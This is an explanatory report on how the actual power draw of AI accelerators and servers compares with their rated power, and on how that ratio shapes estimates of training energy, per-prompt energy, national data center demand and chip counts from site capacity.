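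| TPU type | TPUs per machine | Mean power per machine | Mean power per TPU, without host | Host's share of machine power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4i | 8 | 1,184 W | 75 W | 49% |
| v5e | 8 | 1,171 W | 66 W | 55% |
| v6e | 8 | 2,173 W | 153 W | 44% |
| v4 | 4 | 1,167 W | 164 W | 44% |
| v5p | 4 | 2,176 W | 331 W | 39% |

Schneider and colleagues report that TDP was two to six times the actual average power, so average power was 17–50% of TDP. This is the lowest range from any large operator cited here, and it is based on a whole fleet of production machines. But nobody outside Google can check it or tell which chip is at which end of the range, because the paper's specifications table doesn't list TDP for any of the five chips. The paper makes this comparison in a remark about estimates based on "machine TDP", so the rating probably includes the host.

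Dividing a v5e machine's power by its eight TPUs gives 146 W per chip, more than twice what each TPU draws without the host.

In the same study, Schneider and colleagues ran two jobs that refine an already trained language model, on groups of 32 machines. The v5e machines averaged 1,386 W in one job and 1,728 W in the other. The fleet average of 1,171 W is 84% of the first and 68% of the second, and the v6e results are almost identical. An estimate based on these jobs would therefore overstate the machines' average power over the month by roughly 20–50%. Idle time probably explains part of the difference, though lighter jobs elsewhere in the fleet would also lower the average.

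### Energy per Gemini prompt

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimated that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The accelerators that handled prompts used 58% of this energy, and their host CPUs and memory used 25%. Machines that Google kept idle for traffic spikes and breakdowns used 10%, and cooling and other building overhead used 8%. The estimate excludes training and networks.

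This study gives neither average power nor TDP, so it can't be used to compare actual draw with rated power. It can be used to estimate how much idle machines lower the average draw. Excluding building overhead, idle machines used about 11% of the energy. Schneider and colleagues put a machine's idle power at about 60% of its average power. If that applied to the Gemini machines, they would have been idle about 18% of the time, and their average draw would have been about 8% below their draw while serving prompts.

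Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure, to match how most benchmarks measure energy. They counted only the active accelerators in the most efficient tenth of data centers and got 0.10 Wh. The full figure is 2.4 times as high for the same service.

### Peaks at Microsoft and Alibaba

Some operators compare power draw with the power they provisioned, or with their own past peak. Vercellino and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Patel and colleagues at Microsoft, which found that peak draw was about 3% below provisioned power in training clusters and 21% below it in inference clusters. Training servers reach their peaks together, whereas inference servers handle separate requests and peak at different times.

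A training cluster can peak at 97% of its provisioned power while its servers average about 75% of their rating, because peak draw is higher than average draw. An operator may also provision less power than the servers are rated for, as Meta did. The 3% left unused at Microsoft's peak is therefore compatible with the server tests, and it supports Meta's experience that training leaves little unused power at the site.

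Power draw can also vary widely between chips in the same cluster, which an average doesn't show. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports GPU power in Seren and Kalos, two clusters used to develop language models. About 30% of the GPUs were idle and drew 60 W each, or 15% of their 400 W TDP. But 22.1% of the GPUs in Seren and 12.5% in Kalos drew more than their TDP, and some reached 600 W. A power limit based on the average would have been far too low for the busiest GPUs.

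Alibaba's fleet of 155,410 GPUs in 17 clusters is the largest with public data. The company released 185 days of hourly records of which jobs ran and how busy the GPUs were, but no power readings. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026) uses these records to model the fleet's power draw, including cooling. The modeled draw averaged 55.8 MW (plausible range 46–69 MW), which is 82% of its highest hourly value.

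The 82% figure is the fleet's average draw as a share of its own modeled peak, about 68 MW, not of its rated power. Much of the gap between average and peak comes from growth. The fleet's draw rose by 39%, from 46.3 MW in the first week to 64.3 MW in the last, so the early months lower the average. In the last week, the average was about 94% of the peak. Within a typical day, the highest and lowest hours differed by only 6% of the average draw.

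Li's model can't show how much power GPUs draw relative to TDP, because that ratio is one of its assumptions. For each type of job, Li multiplies the GPU's rated power by a fraction that depends on how busy the GPU was. Li checked these fractions against published measurements and found that the training fraction may overstate average power by 15–45%. An error that scaled every hour's power by the same factor would change the 55.8 MW figure but not the 82%.

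## How much do energy and power estimates depend on the assumed ratio?

Alibaba released no power readings for its GPUs, so Li had to assume how much they draw, as most people who estimate AI energy use have to. For a single training run, the usual assumptions about power per GPU give estimates that differ by almost a factor of two. National estimates also depend on how much time AI servers spend idle, and there is little public data on that.

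### One training run

Meta's 2024 model card for Llama 3.1 lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. To estimate emissions, Meta multiplied the GPU-hours by the H100's 700 W TDP and adjusted for PUE. The table leaves out PUE and compares three values for power per GPU. The middle value is an eighth of the 7.79 kW that the Brookhaven server averaged while training a much smaller Llama model.

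| Basis | Power per GPU | Energy for the run |
|---|---|---|
| TDP of the chip | 0.70 kW | 21.6 GWh |
| Measured server average, divided by eight | 0.97 kW | 30 GWh |
| Rated server power, divided by eight | 1.275 kW | 39.3 GWh |

If the middle value is right, TDP understates the servers' energy use by 28% and the server rating overstates it by 31%. The model card gives emissions of 8,930 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent, based on the local grids' average mix. Replacing 0.70 kW with 0.97 kW would raise that to about 12,400 tonnes.

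The middle value extrapolates from one server to a cluster of 16,000 GPUs. But the benchmark run that trained GPT-3 on 64 servers averaged almost the same, and using its figure would lower the result by less than 2%.

The server rating happens to give a good estimate for the whole site. The total is about 40 GWh after adding NVIDIA's expected average for switches, storage and management, and assuming a PUE of 1.2.

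### Berkeley Lab's formula

A national estimate has to include the hours when servers do nothing. Shehabi and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory treat an AI server as either working or idle:

P_avg = P_op × T_op + P_idle × T_idle

P_avg is the annual average power, P_op the operational power and P_idle the idle power. T_op and T_idle are the shares of the year that the server spends in each state. These are the values in their 2024 report, with power as a percentage of rated server power:

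| Use | Operational power | Share of time operating | Idle power | Annual average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 70% | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| Inference | 70% | 40% | 20% | 40% |

For training servers, average power draw is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.60 of rated power. An estimate that assumed full rated power all year would be 1.67 times as high for training servers and 2.5 times as high for inference servers.

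The 70% is a judgment by Shehabi and colleagues, based on H100 measurements. They found that servers averaged 74% of rated power across the training jobs they analyzed, and estimated 78% for jobs that keep the hardware fully occupied. They chose 70% because they expected commercial servers to also run some lighter work. The choice is reasonable for training, since the nine jobs in their table average 65% of rated power and the five language-model jobs among them average 70%. But they also applied the 70% to inference and to servers with two or four GPUs, which the measurements did not cover.

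The estimates for 2024 to 2028 vary operational power between 60% and 80% of the rating and vary the operating time slightly. Combining all the low values gives an annual average of 50% for training and 35% for inference, while the high values give 71% and 46%.

### The 2026 update

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) updated the model and extended it to 2030. Several industry experts had told the team that the 40% for inference was probably much too high. Operators install enough servers for the busiest hours, so many are mostly idle the rest of the time. The update therefore lowers inference utilization (here, average computational load as a share of the server's maximum) to 20% in 2030.

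The update keeps the 2024 method except where it describes a change, so the 70% presumably still applies. An inference server would then average 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.80, or 30% of its rating, and would use more than half of its electricity while idle.

Smith and colleagues assume that training will account for roughly 20% of AI servers' power in 2030. With that weighting, AI servers overall would draw an average of about 36% of their rated power. Under the 2024 assumption for inference, the average would be 44%.

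They then varied one set of assumptions at a time to see how much US data center electricity use in 2030 would change. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours.

| Scenario | What changes | Electricity use in 2030 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | – | 649 TWh | – |
| Consolidated deployment | 15% fewer AI chips | 578 TWh | −11% |
| Low accelerator lifetime | AI servers last four years, not five | 590 TWh | −9% |
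| High ASIC | 15% more custom chips, such as TPUs | 664 TWh | +2% |
| High inference energy | Idle power and inference utilization both 30% | 782 TWh | +21% |

The last scenario has the largest effect, even though the number and type of servers stay the same. An inference server's average power draw rises from 30% to 42% of its rating. The average across all AI servers rises from 36% to 46%, a 28% increase that matches the one Smith and colleagues report.

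Most of this difference comes from idle power. Raising idle power alone would bring the average for all AI servers to about 43%, while raising inference utilization alone would bring it to 40%. Raising operational power from 70% to 80% of the rating would bring it to only 39%, although that change would matter a great deal for a training run.

### The dispute over idle power

The 20% figure for idle power comes from the Brookhaven server, which drew 18% of its rating when idle. Industry experts told Smith and colleagues that the figure could reach 50% in commercial AI data centers, especially where users expect fast answers. Operators can set a server to stay in a more active state, which shortens the response time but uses more electricity between requests. A hardware architect at a large chip manufacturer supported the 20% figure, but not necessarily for servers that customers have installed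 and reconfigured.

The high inference energy scenario assumes idle power of 30%, a compromise that leaves much of the disputed range untested. Raising idle power to 50% and scaling up from that scenario gives US data center use of roughly 900 TWh in 2030, which is more than the 843 TWh that Smith and colleagues get by combining all their high assumptions.

Google's data suggest that idle power is below 50% of TDP, at least for its own TPUs. Schneider and colleagues report that an idle machine draws about 60% of its average power. Their comparison of TDP with average power implies that the average is 17–50% of TDP, which puts idle power at 10–30%. For idle power to be 50% of TDP, the average would have to be 83%.

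Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of idle. A server with a model loaded that is waiting for the next user may draw more power than a server waiting for its next job. *The 1/W Law* put an H100 with very few requests at 43% of its TDP, much closer to the experts' 50%.

The utilization figures are no more certain. Smith and colleagues write that several experts supported the lower value for inference but that verifiable data are still lacking. The 80% for training also came from conversations with experts. Uptime Institute (2025) put average utilization nearer 70%, even in training clusters. If that figure is the share of time spent training, a training server would average 55% of its rating rather than 60%.

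The formula may also underestimate the power of lightly loaded servers. It gives the same result for a server that runs at full capacity for a fifth of the day and one that runs at a fifth of its capacity all day. In tests, however, power rises steeply with the first few requests and then levels off. If most commercial inference servers are lightly loaded all day, their average power could be well above 30% of the rating, and the reference case would be too low.

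### Energy per chatbot reply

The ratio matters less when other assumptions are even more uncertain. *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates about 0.3 Wh for a typical text reply, a tenth of an often-quoted older figure. It assumes that a reply takes about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, which an H100 running at 10% of its peak computing speed would finish in about one second. Including its share of server and building power, the GPU would use up to 1,500 W. The estimate takes 70% of this, or 1,050 W, which comes to 0.29 Wh over one second.

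The 70% figure comes from tests by Patel and colleagues at Microsoft, in which GPUs running language models typically drew 60–80% of TDP. Epoch AI also considered a study by Luccioni and colleagues that found about 25%, but that system handled 558 requests an hour, one at a time, unlike a busy commercial service.

Both ratios are for the GPU alone, whereas the 1,500 W includes the rest of the server and the building. In the Brookhaven stress test, the other components drew a smaller share of their rating than the GPUs did. Applying that share to those components would lower the estimate by about 9%, to 0.27 Wh.

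Assuming a ratio of 25% throughout would give about 0.1 Wh per reply, and 100% would give 0.4 Wh. The older estimate of 3 Wh assumed that servers run at maximum power, but this explains only a factor of 1.4 in the tenfold difference from Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI attributes the difference mainly to text length, since the older estimate assumed 4,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, while Epoch AI assumed 500 output tokens.

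### Estimates of peak demand

Much of Epoch AI's other work estimates capacity, for which rated power is the appropriate starting point. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives this formula for the peak demand of a GPU cluster:

Power = chip TDP × number of chips × 1.82 × PUE

The 1.82 is the DGX H100's power rating divided by the combined TDP of its eight GPUs. For newer GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies TDP by 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for other computing equipment and 1.4 for the building at peak load, which gives a combined factor of 2.44. Meta's method for Llama also starts from TDP but multiplies it only by PUE. So knowing that an estimate is based on TDP isn't enough to tell whether it is likely to be too high or too low.

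Epoch AI used a rounded multiplier of 2.5 to estimate that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW (a gigawatt is 1,000 MW). It states that this is the power needed if every chip runs at full utilization at once, not actual consumption. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the Electric Power Research Institute with forecasts by Epoch AI, also reports peak demand. Its figures include 5 GW for US AI data centers in 2025 and more than 50 GW by 2030. The paper notes that a site with a 100 MW peak will probably not use that much around the clock.

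Epoch AI assumes that average draw is 60–80% of capacity, attributing the shortfall to idle time and maintenance. The 96 large AI data centers in its database have a combined facility capacity of 19.6 GW. They would use 172 TWh a year at full capacity, or 103–137 TWh at 60–80%.

This is far higher than the 36% that follows from Berkeley Lab's assumptions for 2030, partly because Epoch AI divides by the capacity of the site and Berkeley Lab by the rating of the servers. Meta provisioned its racks at about 68% of their unreduced maximum. If every operator did the same, 36% of the rating would be about 53% of provisioned power. The remaining difference probably comes mostly from Berkeley Lab's low figure for inference utilization.

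The International Energy Agency's (IEA) projection is harder to compare. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projects that data centers worldwide will use about 945 TWh in 2030. The agency calculates energy use from the stock of installed equipment and its operating characteristics. The IEA's *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025) says that the utilization rates come from scientific literature and third-party data but doesn't give their values or a power-to-rating ratio.

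A different ratio could not plausibly explain the gap between the two organizations' US projections. Smith and colleagues put the IEA's figure for 2030 at about 430 TWh and their own at 649 TWh. Even if every AI server in their model sat idle all year, drawing 20% of its rated power, their projection would fall only to about 440 TWh. They attribute the gap to assumptions about how many servers and AI chips manufacturers will ship.

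### Energy and capacity

Using 649 TWh in a year means drawing an average of 74 GW. Smith and colleagues assume that data centers use 50% of their grid connection capacity on average, so they would need 148 GW of capacity. They say this share is poorly documented and attribute its low value to backup requirements and maintenance. At 60%, data centers would need 123 GW.

A higher power-to-rating ratio raises energy use without necessarily raising the capacity needed. In the high inference energy scenario, average draw rises to 89 GW. Smith and colleagues leave the connections at 148 GW because the installed equipment is the same, so the share in use rises to 60%. Dividing 89 GW by the earlier 50% share would give 179 GW, about 30 GW too much.

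Reducing a capacity requirement by an average ratio is also a mistake, because a site's connection has to carry its peak load. At Microsoft, training clusters peaked about 3% below their provisioned power. A connection sized at 60–80% of capacity would be too small for them, even if their average draw over the year were in that range.

Capacity and average draw are easy to confuse because both are measured in gigawatts. In the 2024 report by Shehabi and colleagues, the low case for 2028 is 74 GW of capacity, calculated from 325 TWh by assuming that average draw is 50% of capacity. The average draw would be 37 GW. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) compares a possible 100 GW of US AI power demand in 2030 with the average of 120 GW that US industry used in 2025. If the 100 GW is peak capacity, as Epoch AI's power figures usually are, the comparable average would be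 60–80 GW.

### Counting chips from a site's power

Analysts also work in the opposite direction and estimate the number of chips from a site's power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how it estimates capacity from satellite images of cooling equipment, permits and company statements, and then calculates:

Chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

IT power is the site's capacity for computing equipment, and chip power is the chip's TDP. Server overhead covers the other parts of the server, and IT overhead, set at 1.14, covers equipment such as network switches. An H100 has a TDP of 0.7 kW and a server overhead of 1.82, so each one needs 0.7 × 1.82 × 1.14, or about 1.45 kW, of IT power. At that rate, 100 MW would support about 69,000 H100s.

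Using full TDP is correct here because the site's power is also a peak value. If the 100 MW were instead a metered average at a site that averages 70% of capacity, the formula would still give 69,000 chips, but the site would have room for about 98,000. Conversely, dividing a site's capacity by the average draw per chip overestimates the number of chips.

The formula also gives too few chips if the operator sets a power limit below TDP, as Meta did at its 150 MW site. For GB200 systems, Epoch AI uses a combined overhead of 1.74, or 2.09 kW per 1,200 W GPU. Even if all 150 MW were for computing equipment, the formula would give about 72,000 GPUs, 13% fewer than the 83,000 Meta installed. Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so at a site like this the power limit would add less error than the power estimate.
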